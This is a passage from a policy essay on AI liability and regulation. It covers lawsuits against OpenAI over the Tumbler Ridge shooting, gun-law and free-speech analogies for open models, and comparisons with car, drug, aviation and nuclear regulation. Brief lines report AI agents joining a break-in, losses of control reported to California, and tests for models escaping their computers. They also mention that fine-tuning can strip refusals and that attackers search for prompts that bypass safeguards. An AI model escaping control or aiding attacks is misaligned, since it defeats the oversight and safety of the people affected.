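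Families of seven victims sued in April, accusing OpenAI of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the attack. In September, 30 more people who had been at the school sued, including students, teachers and a principal. Their main new allegation is that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but the department responsible for public relations overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

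Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations had played a part and called it "absolutely false" that the head of that department had been involved. Sam Altman has apologized to the town for not alerting the police. The apology doesn't settle the legal question, because a person can regret a decision that the law allowed.

OpenAI has asked the court in California to dismiss these cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. It says the witnesses and records are there, and that the cases involve the province's policing, mental-health care, gun laws and schools, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). But the people who decided not to call the police worked for OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco. The province doesn't seem eager to have the cases moved there. Its premier, David Eby, accused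 OpenAI of walking away from mediation and said that the government intended to join the litigation, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026). Canadian courts also cap damages for pain and suffering, so both sides have a reason to care where a trial takes place.

Neither group of cases has produced a reported ruling on whether OpenAI is liable. If the California court sends the Tumbler Ridge suits to Canada, it will do so without deciding liability.

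### Would Smith & Wesson's test make an AI company liable?

The Supreme Court's test is an interpretation of federal law, so it doesn't control suits under the laws of Florida, California or British Columbia. It is still a useful guide to how judges think about aiding a crime. The table applies the test to two simplified cases.

| Question | A chatbot answers a routine question about a gun | Employees flag a user as dangerous and ban the account, but don't call the police |
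|---|---|---|
| Is there a specific crime that the company helped with? | Perhaps, if the user relied on the answer | Perhaps, if the user relied on answers from before the ban |
| Did the company act, or fail to act? | It acted, because its model wrote the answer | The main complaint is that it failed to act |
| Was this routine business? | Yes. Hunters and novelists ask the same thing | Answering was routine, but reviewing this user was not |
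| Did the company want the crime to succeed? | No. It didn't know about the crime | No. It tried to stop the user from using its product |
| Is this aiding and abetting? | Almost certainly not | Probably not |

Aiding and abetting requires more than knowledge, which explains the result in the right-hand column even though the company knew so much more. A company that bans a customer acts against the customer's plan rather than trying to make it succeed, even if the company should have done more.

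A company could be liable if it kept helping a user after learning of a planned crime. Suppose a manager read a user's plan for an attack, restored the account because the user paid for an expensive subscription, and let the model keep answering questions about the plan. The company would then be helping a particular person commit a particular crime. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug wholesaler that had encouraged a small-town doctor to buy far more morphine than any honest practice needed. The sales went so far beyond ordinary business that a jury could infer the wholesaler wanted the illegal trade to continue.

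Software makes it harder to say what a company knows. In Tumbler Ridge, people reviewed the conversations, while Joshi's complaint in the Florida case is partly that nobody did. Courts haven't settled whether a company "knows" something that only its software has processed. If they decided that it does, a developer with a billion users would know of a vast number of possible crimes, but if it never does, companies could avoid liability by keeping employees from reviewing conversations.

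### Negligence and defective design

Gun plaintiffs often have to prove aiding and abetting because PLCAA blocks easier claims. People suing an AI company can use those claims directly.

*Negligence* doesn't require the company to want anything bad to happen. A plaintiff has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the harm. One famous way to judge reasonable care comes from a judge named Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that a precaution is required when

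cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

To use invented numbers, suppose a company's reviewers find 1,000 users a year who seem to be planning violence. Reporting all of them to the police would cost $2 million a year and prevent one death every two years on average. If the law values a life at $10 million, the benefit is $5 million a year, so the company would be negligent not to report them. But almost none of those users would have hurt anyone. If each police visit does $4,000 worth of harm in fear, embarrassment and lost privacy, the total cost rises to $6 million a year, and it becomes reasonable not to report everyone. The company could still be negligent if it failed to report the few most alarming cases. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but they have to weigh the same factors.

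A claim of *defective design* concerns the product, not the company's behavior. In many states, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm at an acceptable cost. Joshi could point to a version of ChatGPT that tracks warning signs across a conversation. OpenAI could reply that such a version would constantly interrupt hunters, crime writers and worried parents. Researchers could help settle the dispute by running the current and alternative versions on the same large set of conversations and counting the threats each catches and the harmless users each interrupts.

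A court would first have to accept that ChatGPT is a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia wasn't liable to two readers who relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability law applied to the book's paper and binding but not to the ideas in it. If ChatGPT's answers are like the encyclopedia's entries, OpenAI should win on this point.

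A federal judge in Florida was more receptive to such claims in May 2025, refusing to dismiss claims that included product liability in a suit over the death of a teenager who had used the chatbot app Character.AI (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025). The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court has reviewed that distinction. The distinction would help Joshi's claim that ChatGPT should have connected the warning signs more than it would help a claim that a particular fact about a gun was too dangerous to give.

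If ChatGPT were a gun, PLCAA would make most of this irrelevant, because its rule about criminal acts would treat the shooter's crime as the only proximate cause, even if a better design could have prevented the harm. In ordinary negligence law, a crime doesn't automatically free a careless company from liability. A hotel that doesn't put working locks on its guests' doors can be liable for a burglary, because the locks were supposed to prevent burglary.

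### The duty to warn

OpenAI's argument that it had no duty to warn relies on an old rule. In most US states, people don't have to protect strangers from somebody else's crime, even when a phone call would be enough. The main exception is for those with a special relationship to the criminal or the victim, such as a jailer or a school.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court extended this to therapists. A patient had told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could identify. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the man and released him. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her two months later. The court held that a therapist who finds that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Not every state has followed the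 ruling.

Some of the same facts help the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. People trained to assess threats allegedly read what the user had written and judged the danger credible. But a therapist has met the patient and has a professional relationship with them, while OpenAI's reviewers had only the text of a stranger's conversations. The law would also have to cover a threat to "a school" or "people", whereas the patient's victim in the therapist case was a particular woman. OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations show an "imminent and credible" risk. A plan with no date might be credible but not imminent, and the reviewers and the company may have disagreed about this.

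A duty that depends on what employees have read could backfire, because a company could reduce its legal risk by reviewing fewer suspicious conversations. A law could avoid this by requiring every large deployer to have a reasonable system for finding and assessing threats, and to report those above a stated threshold. Tim Marple, who once worked on OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves, and contrasted self-regulation with a requirement to report violent threats. Such a law would also need to protect users, for example by limiting what the company can hand over and punishing police who misuse the reports.

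### Should AI developers have a shield?

Congress shielded the gun industry from many lawsuits partly because defending one can ruin even a company that wins. A general-purpose model has far more users than a gun maker has customers. If one user in ten million committed a serious crime after asking a chatbot about it, a company with a billion users would face 100 potential lawsuits. A large company could afford to defend itself, but a university or small developer that publishes open weights might stop releasing models. Fear of lawsuits might also make companies refuse harmless questions or report too many people to the police, and users harmed by this would be unable to sue anybody.

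Supporters of a liability shield can also argue that a jury is badly placed to set safety policy. It sees one terrible outcome and a grieving family, but not the millions of people the same feature helped. Juries may also make incompatible demands, with one blaming a company for reading private conversations and another for not reading them.

The main objection to shielding companies from liability is that liability gives them a reason to be careful before any regulator has worked out what to require. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and reduces the chance of a $2 billion disaster from 5% to 1%. It prevents $80 million of expected harm, so a company that would have to pay for the disaster should buy it. Under a shield like SB 3444's, a company that skips the safeguard through carelessness would pay nothing to the victims. It would still risk its reputation, but perhaps that risk wouldn't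 be enough to justify spending $50 million.

The same example shows that liability alone isn't enough either. A company worth only $500 million can't lose more than that, so the safeguard would save it just $20 million in expected payments, and it might take the risk even without a shield. Supporters of SB 3444 can therefore reasonably argue that for the largest disasters, lawsuits are a poor deterrent and safety rules matter more, so it might make sense to trade lawsuits for rules. But the bill would give up the lawsuits in return for published documents, which are a weak substitute for enforced rules. A fairer trade could have used Illinois's new audit law and protected only developers that pass an audit against a demanding standard.

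Lawsuits also bring out information. Judges can order a company to hand over emails, test results and complaints, and the Tumbler Ridge cases may reveal who decided not to call the police, and why. If a liability shield ends a case at the start, regulators and victims lose this way of getting information.

Researchers can't easily tell whether PLCAA made gun companies less careful, because it took effect in every state at once. The best argument for the law depends on the fact that manufacturers can't control a pistol after it is sold. That argument could support shielding open-weight developers from liability if they tested their models carefully before release, but it is much weaker for companies that host their models. SB 3444 would treat both kinds of developer alike.

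## Does the case for gun rights apply to AI?

PLCAA protects the companies that make and sell guns, but gun-rights advocates also defend the public's freedom to own them. Some writers and technology executives want powerful AI to be just as widely available. They argue that wide access makes people safer, because the well-meaning majority can defend itself, and that people have a right to the technology. Evidence about crime could refute the first argument, but people can have a right to a technology even if some of them misuse it badly.

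### A good guy with an AI model

Dylan Dean's *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke* (September 2023) responds to people who compare AI with nuclear weapons. Dean argues that nobody can stop a nuclear attack once the missiles are in the air, so safety depends on the few owners being rational and fearing retaliation. With guns, he says, another armed person can stop a mass shooter. Dean expects tyranny if only the state has guns and plunder if only criminals do.

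Dean thinks intelligence works the same way. A defendant without a lawyer is at a disadvantage against a prosecutor, and giving the defendant a lawyer restores the balance. Open-weight models such as Llama 2 could likewise keep the public's abilities close to those of large companies, while regulation would leave the best AI to a few firms.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar case in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, published in the Wall Street Journal on July 28, 2026, calling a balance of power the foundation of safety (Zuckerberg, 2026). Meta's longer August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, also uses the example of lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win in court with a bad case, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Zuckerberg makes the same argument about hacking. A single owner of a superintelligent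 hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to repair their systems.

Meta would benefit if governments accepted this argument. Fortune (2026) notes that the company has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), it is publishing the weights of new models. Meta's interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

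Three days after the op-ed, David Wroe (2026) compared it to the saying that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. In *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble*, which Open Forum republished as *Balance of terror*, he imagines giving "very big guns" to all 8.3 billion people on Earth and hoping that the good ones outshoot the bad. Cold War strategists struggled to keep two nuclear powers stable, and Wroe sees no reason to expect billions of players to settle into a balance. Even if they eventually did, he writes, a period of "carnage" might come first.

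Wroe also accuses Zuckerberg of offering a false choice between access for everyone and control by a government and one or two companies. Elected governments could, in principle, regulate AI without keeping it for themselves. But Zuckerberg's worry has some basis, since the Trump administration decided who could first use one OpenAI model this summer.

Wroe wrote that gun-death statistics show the "good guy" principle doesn't reduce harm. In *Anti-Gun Argument Used to Discourage Widespread AI Really Means Put AI Everywhere*, the gun-rights columnist Tom Knighton (2026) objects that these statistics combine murders, suicides, accidents and justified killings, and leave out the times a gun protected someone, which he puts at between 500,000 and a couple of million a year. Knighton concludes that if this is Wroe's best argument, everyone should have AI, "even our pets".

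Knighton is right that a count of deaths can't show whether guns do more harm than good. But the number of defensive uses is one of the most disputed figures in gun research.

### How often do people defend themselves with guns?

The two best-known estimates differ by a factor of 22. National Research Council's *Firearms and Violence* (2005) compares the surveys behind them:

| | National Crime Victimization Survey | National Self-Defense Survey |
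|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | The US Census Bureau | A private polling firm |
| Sample | About 100,000 people | 4,997 people |
| Response rate | About 95% | Somewhere between 14% and 61% |
| Whom it asked about self-defense | People who had already reported being the victim of certain crimes | Everyone |
| Estimated defensive uses a year | About 116,000 | About 2.5 million |

The government survey probably misses some cases. It doesn't count a person who scared off a trespasser, and it has no direct question about guns. Someone who was carrying a gun illegally may also not want to tell a government interviewer. In one experiment, researchers asked the same people both sets of questions, and the government's questions produced about a third as many reports, which explains part of the gap.

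The private survey has the opposite problem. Its estimate implies that about 1.3% of adults used a gun defensively in a year, or roughly 67 people in the sample. The government's figure would imply three. If 64 people out of nearly 5,000 exaggerated, misjudged a harmless encounter or remembered an older incident as recent, that would explain the whole difference. *Defensive Gun Uses*, an analysis of a later telephone survey, points out that a few false reports can produce a large overestimate even if everyone who did use a gun defensively fails to report it.

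At least 19 other surveys produced figures similar to the higher one, but surveys can agree and still be wrong if they share a weakness. The National Research Council found no factual basis for deciding which direction the errors go. According to The Trace (2022), RAND considers 2.5 million "not plausible" and the government's figure probably too low. Knighton's lowest figure is more than four times the government's, so Knighton's range omits the low end of the disputed estimates.

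Even a reliable count of defensive gun uses wouldn't settle whether guns make people safer. Some incidents that people report as self-defense may legally be assaults, and both sides in a fight may think they were defending themselves. But no survey can count the burglars who stayed away because they thought a homeowner might be armed.

### What happened when more people carried guns?

Laws on carrying guns in public are a more direct test, because they change how many ordinary people are armed. Around 1980, only five states gave most adults a right to carry a concealed gun, according to the Manhattan Institute. Most others later adopted "shall-issue" laws, under which officials must give a permit to anyone who qualifies. Now 29 states require no permit.

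RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) gave its top grade to the evidence that shall-issue laws increase gun violence. If the "good guy" argument were right, crime should have fallen under these laws.

In *Guns in Public*, Parker describes a July 2026 study of eleven states that dropped their permit requirements for carrying guns between 2015 and 2019. Parker compared monthly police crime reports from those states with reports from states that hadn't changed their laws. In the following year, violent crime rose by about 7% and gun assaults by about 12%, while assaults with other weapons didn't change significantly. Property crime didn't fall, as it might have if armed citizens were scaring off thieves. Earlier studies of such laws found mixed effects or none, and Parker's covers only one year in mostly less urban states. Gun assaults also began rising after the laws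 passed but before they took effect. Parker thinks gun owners had started carrying early, though something else could have caused the rise.

John Lott, whose Crime Prevention Research Center supports wider carrying, draws the opposite conclusion. In a California Insider op-ed, he points out that more Americans now carry guns while the murder rate was heading for a record low in 2025. But this is only a before-and-after comparison. Lott's research with Carl Moody is a better answer to critics. Lott and Moody measured carrying by the number of permit holders, and NRA-ILA reports that they found no significant increase in gun thefts and no sign that police became less effective.

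Overall, the evidence is against the claim that arming more people reduces crime, at least in a country that already has so many guns. It applies less to AI. Parker's results suggest that carrying guns makes public arguments more dangerous, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a pistol within reach during a quarrel. A gun also protects its owner mainly by threatening or injuring someone, whereas a model can protect its user without threatening anyone, for example by helping a programmer repair software.

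### Can defenders keep up with hackers?

Defenders have advantages in cybersecurity. A software company can search its own code for flaws before attackers see the program, and it can send each fix to millions of customers. Zuckerberg also argues that defenders will have more computing power, so they will get more out of the same model. He cites Hugging Face, which he says relied on widely available open models to repair its systems after this summer's break-in.

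The trouble is that an attacker may need only one flaw. As an invented example, suppose a hospital's network has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one, independently of the others:

| Flaws left | Chance that the attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | over 99.99% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 1 | 10% |

Fixing the first 90 flaws makes the hospital only somewhat safer, and most of the benefit comes from fixing the last few. So Zuckerberg could be right that widespread AI will eventually make software much more secure, while Wroe is right that the years before then could be very bad.

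Those last few flaws are often in equipment that nobody maintains. Zuckerberg expects wide access to help with this "long tail" of neglected systems, and it will when the owner can change the software. But a hospital may not be able to alter an old scanner without the manufacturer's help, whichever AI model it uses. Some small businesses may never ask a model to look for flaws, and attackers can target those businesses.

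Equal access to a model doesn't give people equal power, either. Zuckerberg's plan includes free versions for everyone and an auction for more computing power. A criminal gang with money could run thousands of copies of a model against a dentist's office that uses the free version.

Zuckerberg's proposals for the near future are more cautious than the slogan about good guys with guns. He wants developers to give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that officials can protect critical systems before release. He also writes that society must make sure defenders have *more* power than attackers, as police have more weapons than criminals, which is quite different from Dean's evenly armed public. Zuckerberg and Wroe both want defenders to have a head start, but in practice they mainly disagree about whether to delay a release if defenders aren't ready. Zuckerberg warns that the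 United States could lose its lead after even a month's delay.

Platformer, a technology newsletter, criticizes Zuckerberg for treating AI safety as a question of who has power, when people may lose control of the systems. Zuckerberg answers that many agents with different goals would keep one another in check. Hundreds of agents joined in the Hugging Face break-in, which gives reason to doubt this. But those agents all ran on one company's models, and agents from rival companies might not cooperate as readily.

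### Why biological weapons are different

Dean's reasoning implies that a biological weapon is more like a nuclear missile than a gun. Dean wants nuclear weapons in few hands because nobody can stop an attack once it begins. An ordinary person with a biology model can't stop an epidemic either, whereas an armed bystander might stop a shooter.

Defenders are also much slower to stop a new disease than to fix a software flaw. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and researchers designed a vaccine within days. But large vaccination campaigns in Europe and the United States didn't begin until December, because companies had to test the vaccines and build up production. AI could speed up vaccine design, but that was already the quickest step. People also have to agree to be vaccinated, while many computers install security updates automatically.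 A disease can spread widely during these delays. If cases doubled every week unchecked, one case would become a million in 20 weeks.

Zuckerberg would address biological risks with more than wide access to AI. *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that he wants governments and other institutions to coordinate on these risks. In his August essay, he says developers should keep reducing them in their models and governments should limit the production and distribution of harmful materials. He also wants regulators to approve new treatments faster.

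Wroe argues from this exception that if the strategy doesn't work for the most dangerous use of AI, it can't be very reliable against cyberattacks. That doesn't quite follow, because defenders can repair software far faster than they can vaccinate a population. But the exception does show that wide access doesn't always make people safer.

Zuckerberg points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to appear, but the first example could be a pandemic. Past restraint is also weaker evidence if some people held back because they lacked skills that a model now supplies.

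### Is there a right to powerful technology?

Wide access might be a right even if it were dangerous. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics sets out the moral argument that people have a right to defend themselves, and therefore to reasonable means of doing so, and that guns are especially effective. On this view, critics must show both that guns do more harm than good and that the harm is great enough to override the right.

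A reply, also from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, uses the example of prisoners, who can't forfeit their right to defend themselves against a wrongful attack. Few people think the state must therefore give them access to guns, so a right to self-defense doesn't automatically include a right to the most effective weapon. Applied to AI, the self-defense argument works well for a model that spots scams or repairs a home computer. It works less well for one that can break into other people's computers, unless safer tools would leave the owner defenseless.

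In *The Right to Bear Technology* (2025), Katherine Boyle, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, observes that the Second Amendment is the only one of the 27 amendments that gives Americans a right to a specific technology. Boyle credits that heritage, along with Cold War military spending, for the American belief that everyone should be free to use new inventions. Boyle admits that the Constitution doesn't specifically protect most technology, so the essay describes a tradition more than a legal right. The amendment's wording also counts against extending it to other tools, since the people who wrote it named only arms.

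*OSD 384*, an issue of the gun-rights newsletter Open Source Defense written after Anthropic's Fable model came back online, says technology companies usually defend their freedom with the First Amendment, which protects speech. As technology becomes more dangerous, the newsletter argues, the Second Amendment becomes "the better fit", because it accepts that a technology is dangerous and still lets many people have it. A gun-rights advocate therefore doesn't have to play down what AI can do, as people who defend it as speech tend to.

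### Could a model count as "arms"?

Courts would assess that idea under two Supreme Court decisions. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Court held that individuals have a right to keep a handgun at home for self-defense. The right covers weapons that a person can carry, including kinds that didn't exist in 1791. It doesn't cover "dangerous and unusual" weapons, which the Court contrasted with those in common use for lawful purposes. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Court struck down New York's rule that people had to show a special need before they could carry a gun. *Bruen* also introduced the comparison with historical gun laws that the Court later used in *Hemani*.

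The Second Amendment right covers more than guns. Ruben (2023) argues that *Heller* covers a much wider range of weapons than most people realize, although nearly all the cases are about guns. Weaver (2022), in *Everything Is Not Terminator Ai and Autonomous Weapons Under the Second Amendment*, expects military AI to reach consumers, for example in drones that guard their owners or home security systems that use force. A court could plausibly classify such products as arms.

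It is much harder to argue that the right to bear arms covers a general-purpose chatbot. People mostly use chatbots to write and look things up, and the fact that a kitchen knife can be a weapon doesn't make every kitchen tool one. A person can carry a small model on a phone, but not the racks of chips that a frontier model needs. A hosted model also belongs to someone other than the user, and the Second Amendment restricts governments but doesn't oblige a company to supply anyone.

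The "common use" test would also be hard to apply to AI. More than a billion people use AI, but only a few organizations have used the models with the strongest hacking abilities. If the government restricts a new model on its first day, the model never becomes common, and the government can then call it unusual. But if the developer publishes the weights first, millions of people may have the model before any court rules.

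Winning this argument might not help developers much. *Heller* described conditions on the commercial sale of arms as presumptively lawful, and the federal license for gun makers has survived. Under *Bruen*, a government could also point to old laws on gunpowder. In 1784, for instance, New York barred people in the city from keeping more than 28 pounds of it in one place, because a fire could destroy the neighbors' houses. A limit on the size of unlicensed training runs would have a similar purpose and work in a similar way, though a judge might well find the resemblance too loose.

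### When encryption was a weapon

Programmers have already fought a government that classed their work as weaponry, and they mostly relied on the First Amendment. In the early 1990s, the US government put strong encryption software on its list of munitions and required a license to export it, to keep foreign governments and criminals from hiding their messages. Companies could export weak versions fairly easily. These often used 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations, and in 1997 a graduate student broke one in three and a half hours.

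Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the code with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a license. He sued, arguing that he couldn't freely teach or discuss his own ideas. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge agreed in 1996 that computer code can be speech, and an appeals panel ruled for him in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. The case is therefore not binding, though it is influential.

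Encryption is also an easier case for open access than AI. Criminals use encryption too, but it mainly protects information, whereas the same AI model can help both defenders and attackers find security flaws.

In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Alex Mark and Aaron Scher apply the case to AI. The appeals panel's reasoning was about source code, which programmers write and read. Mark and Scher think the training methods that engineers write down and discuss are probably protected speech. They think a model's weights probably aren't, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one, and the weights are instructions for a machine rather than communication with people. Critics can reply that a language model's whole function is to produce language, so its weights are hard to separate from what it expresses. Mark and Scher support restrictions on dangerous AI, but they advise lawmakers to assume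 that courts will give it strong protection.

### Does a license restrain speech in advance?

US courts are especially suspicious of *prior restraints*, laws that stop people from publishing something rather than punishing them afterward. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government hadn't justified stopping them. A judge did block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

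Licenses get somewhat gentler treatment. Mark and Scher say that one that restricts speech should have four safeguards:

- clear standards for approval
- a prompt decision
- review by a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

Some of these safeguards would be hard to meet under current proposals. "Could threaten public safety" isn't a clear standard, and models go out of date so quickly that a six-month review may amount to a refusal. The last safeguard is the hardest to meet, because many supporters of licensing want developers to prove that a model is safe before release, while free-speech law would make the government prove that it is dangerous.

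The safeguards may not apply if a court decides that a license regulates what a model does rather than what it says. The government would then have to show only that the rule is substantially related to an important interest. A test of whether a model can escape from its computer fits fairly well as a rule about what the model does. A test of whether it will explain how to make a biological weapon is closer to a rule about content, which must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think such a rule could meet that standard. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

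### The right to compute

A regulator could avoid much of this by licensing chips and data centers, which Mark and Scher consider outside the First Amendment. "Right to compute" laws are meant to protect this hardware from such regulation. Montana enacted the first in April 2025. Under it, the government may restrict people's private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The interests it lists include stopping fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes. The law also requires a risk-management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio have proposed similar laws.

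Courts normally uphold a business regulation if the legislature had any rational reason for it, so Montana's test is much stricter than usual. Suppose a Montana agency wanted to require a license for training runs above a certain amount of compute, to help prevent an AI-enabled pandemic. That is clearly a compelling interest. But the agency would also have to show that the license was necessary, even though no such pandemic has happened and a milder rule, such as a duty to report large training runs, might be enough. Developers could also argue that a compute threshold covers many harmless models and misses some dangerous smaller ones.

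Still, these laws protect less than their name suggests. A state law can't block a federal licensing requirement, and Montana's legislature could pass another law exempting AI from this one. The word "lawful" also weakens the guarantee, because a legislature decides what is lawful. And a right to own computers doesn't include a right to use a company's hosted model.

### What calling AI a weapon invites

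Both sides take a risk when they compare AI with guns. Someone who calls a frontier model a weapon to justify requiring a license gives its owner a reason to claim protection under *Heller*. A supporter of control would do better to compare the model with a machine gun than with a pistol, because the Supreme Court treats machine guns as weapons a government may ban.

If a court recognized a right to bear AI, developers could face the rules that gun makers already accept, including federal licenses, background checks on buyers and export controls. Bernstein avoided such rules by denying that his program was a weapon, but Open Source Defense would have AI companies admit that their programs are weapons.

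## Is another regulated technology a better comparison?

Anyone who would rather not call AI a weapon can compare it with other regulated technologies. The usual choices are cars, drugs, aircraft, nuclear technology and encryption. The table compares them with guns and frontier AI models, using US rules.

| Technology | What needs official permission | What officials can measure | Range of uses | Ease of copying | Worst case | Maker's control after sale |
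|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | Making and dealing; in some states, buying | The buyer's record; the gun's mechanism | Narrow | Hard, though 3D printers help | Dozens of deaths in one attack | Almost none |
| Cars | Driving | Braking, crash protection, a driver's skill | Narrow | Hard | Dozens of deaths in one attack | Some, through recalls and software updates |
| Drugs | Selling each new drug; prescribing it | Effects on patients in trials | Narrow for each drug | Moderate; it takes a chemist and a factory | Thousands of injuries before anyone notices | Some, through recalls |
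| Airliners | The design, each plane, the pilots and the airline | How often parts fail; a pilot's skill | Narrow | Very hard | Thousands of deaths | Considerable, through required inspections and repairs |
| Nuclear technology | Each reactor, its operators and the material | Radiation; the weight of uranium or plutonium | Fairly narrow | Very hard | Millions of deaths, from weapons | Limited, but officials inspect the owner |
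| Encryption | Some exports | The length of the key | Wide | Trivial | Crimes that police can't uncover | None over a published program |
| Frontier AI | Nothing yet | Training compute; scores on tests of dangerous abilities | Very wide | Trivial for anyone who has the weights | Unknown, possibly millions of deaths | Strong if hosted, none if downloaded |

Nuclear technology is the closest match to AI in how bad the worst case could be, which is the main reason people want strict control of AI. Encryption is the closest match in having many uses and being easy to copy, which are the main obstacles to control. None of the other six technologies combines all three features.

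Guns aren't the best match on any of these features, but gun law deals with customers who want to hurt someone. Most safety rules can largely ignore that problem, because people such as pilots and patients nearly always want the same thing as the regulator.

### Cars, drugs and aircraft

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards and can sell new cars without the federal government's prior approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tests some cars after they go on sale and can order a recall, while states license the drivers.

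A similar system for AI would set standards, let developers release models without waiting, and order repairs when something went wrong. It would suit hosted models, because a developer can repair the model for every user at once, while many owners never bring in a recalled car. But car safety has improved partly because crashes are common and each one does limited harm. Nearly 40,000 people die on US roads in a year, which gives officials plenty of evidence about what to fix. A pandemic could do far more harm than a car crash, so officials would not want to learn from repeated ones. One proposal would also require AI users to hold a kind of driver's licence, which would share a weakness of the driving test by measuring skill and not intent.

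Before a company can sell a drug, it usually has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), through trials on patients, that the drug works for a particular condition and is safe enough. The trials start with a few dozen people and grow, so they should reveal a dangerous drug early. The comparison fits AI in one important way, because AI developers can't predict everything their products will do either. Drug regulation has inspired proposals to approve AI models in stages.

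The R Street Institute objects to an "FDA for algorithms" for several reasons. Judging AI in policing takes different knowledge from judging AI in games, and existing agencies already have much of that knowledge. Companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many official assessments would be out of date before anyone finished them. An auditor also has to weigh privacy against accuracy or safety, and there is no scientifically correct way to rank them.

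The objection about expertise is strong against a regulator for all uses of AI. It is weaker against one that tests only frontier models for a few dangers, since help with a biological weapon is dangerous whatever industry the model was built for. Updates are a harder problem. The FDA lets drug companies make minor changes without new trials, and an AI regulator could treat small updates the same way, but a small amount of extra training can remove a model's refusals. The point about values applies more to disputes over fairness than to a test of whether a model explains how to make nerve gas.

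Drug trials are also a limited comparison for AI testing because they estimate what a drug does to typical patients, who aren't trying to make it more dangerous. Attackers search for the one prompt that gets past an AI system's safeguards, so good results across thousands of ordinary users are weak evidence about what the worst user could do. US law deals with the deliberate misuse of drugs separately, through rules that look much more like gun control. Opioid makers must also register with the Drug Enforcement Administration, which limits how much they can produce each year, and patients need a prescription.

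In *How to Regulate AI?*, Mukunda (2025) proposes airlines as the model for regulating AI. Mukunda notes that many of AI's biggest promoters also fear it. Sam Altman has speculated that AI could break into essential computer systems or design a biological weapon, and Elon Musk has called it potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Mukunda adds that even if nothing like that happens, badly designed AI could be very dangerous in critical uses such as self-driving cars.

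Aviation's record makes it an attractive model. Flying was once dangerous and is now extremely safe, even though airlines and plane makers compete hard, partly because the industry learns from failures. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but doesn't write the safety rules, so it can freely criticize the agency that does, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots can also report near misses confidentially. AI has near misses too, including the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to California. Under a system like aviation's, other developers could have learned from all of them.

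Aviation's safety calculations are harder to apply to AI. The FAA expects any single kind of failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test a plane for that long, so engineers calculate the rate from how often the parts fail. If a plane has three control systems and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000). But multiplying the rates is valid only if the failures are independent. Three copies of an AI model have the same flaws, so a prompt that makes one fail will probably make the others fail too, and the two extra copies may add almost no safety.

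The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led the plane's software to push the nose down. Regulators who rely on AI companies to test their own models could make a similar mistake.

### The nuclear analogy

In 2023, leading AI scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Altman suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors.

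Researchers have written a good deal about this comparison. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works, mostly found by searching academic databases and the web with terms such as "arms control" and "artificial intelligence". To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI's risks or governance and explicitly draw lessons from nuclear history, theory or institutions. Hatz sorted the works into four problem areas:

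- Early development: Physicists had limited success in keeping research on nuclear fission secret, and Soviet spies got into the US bomb project. One author concludes that AI developers shouldn't put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will keep their rivals far behind.
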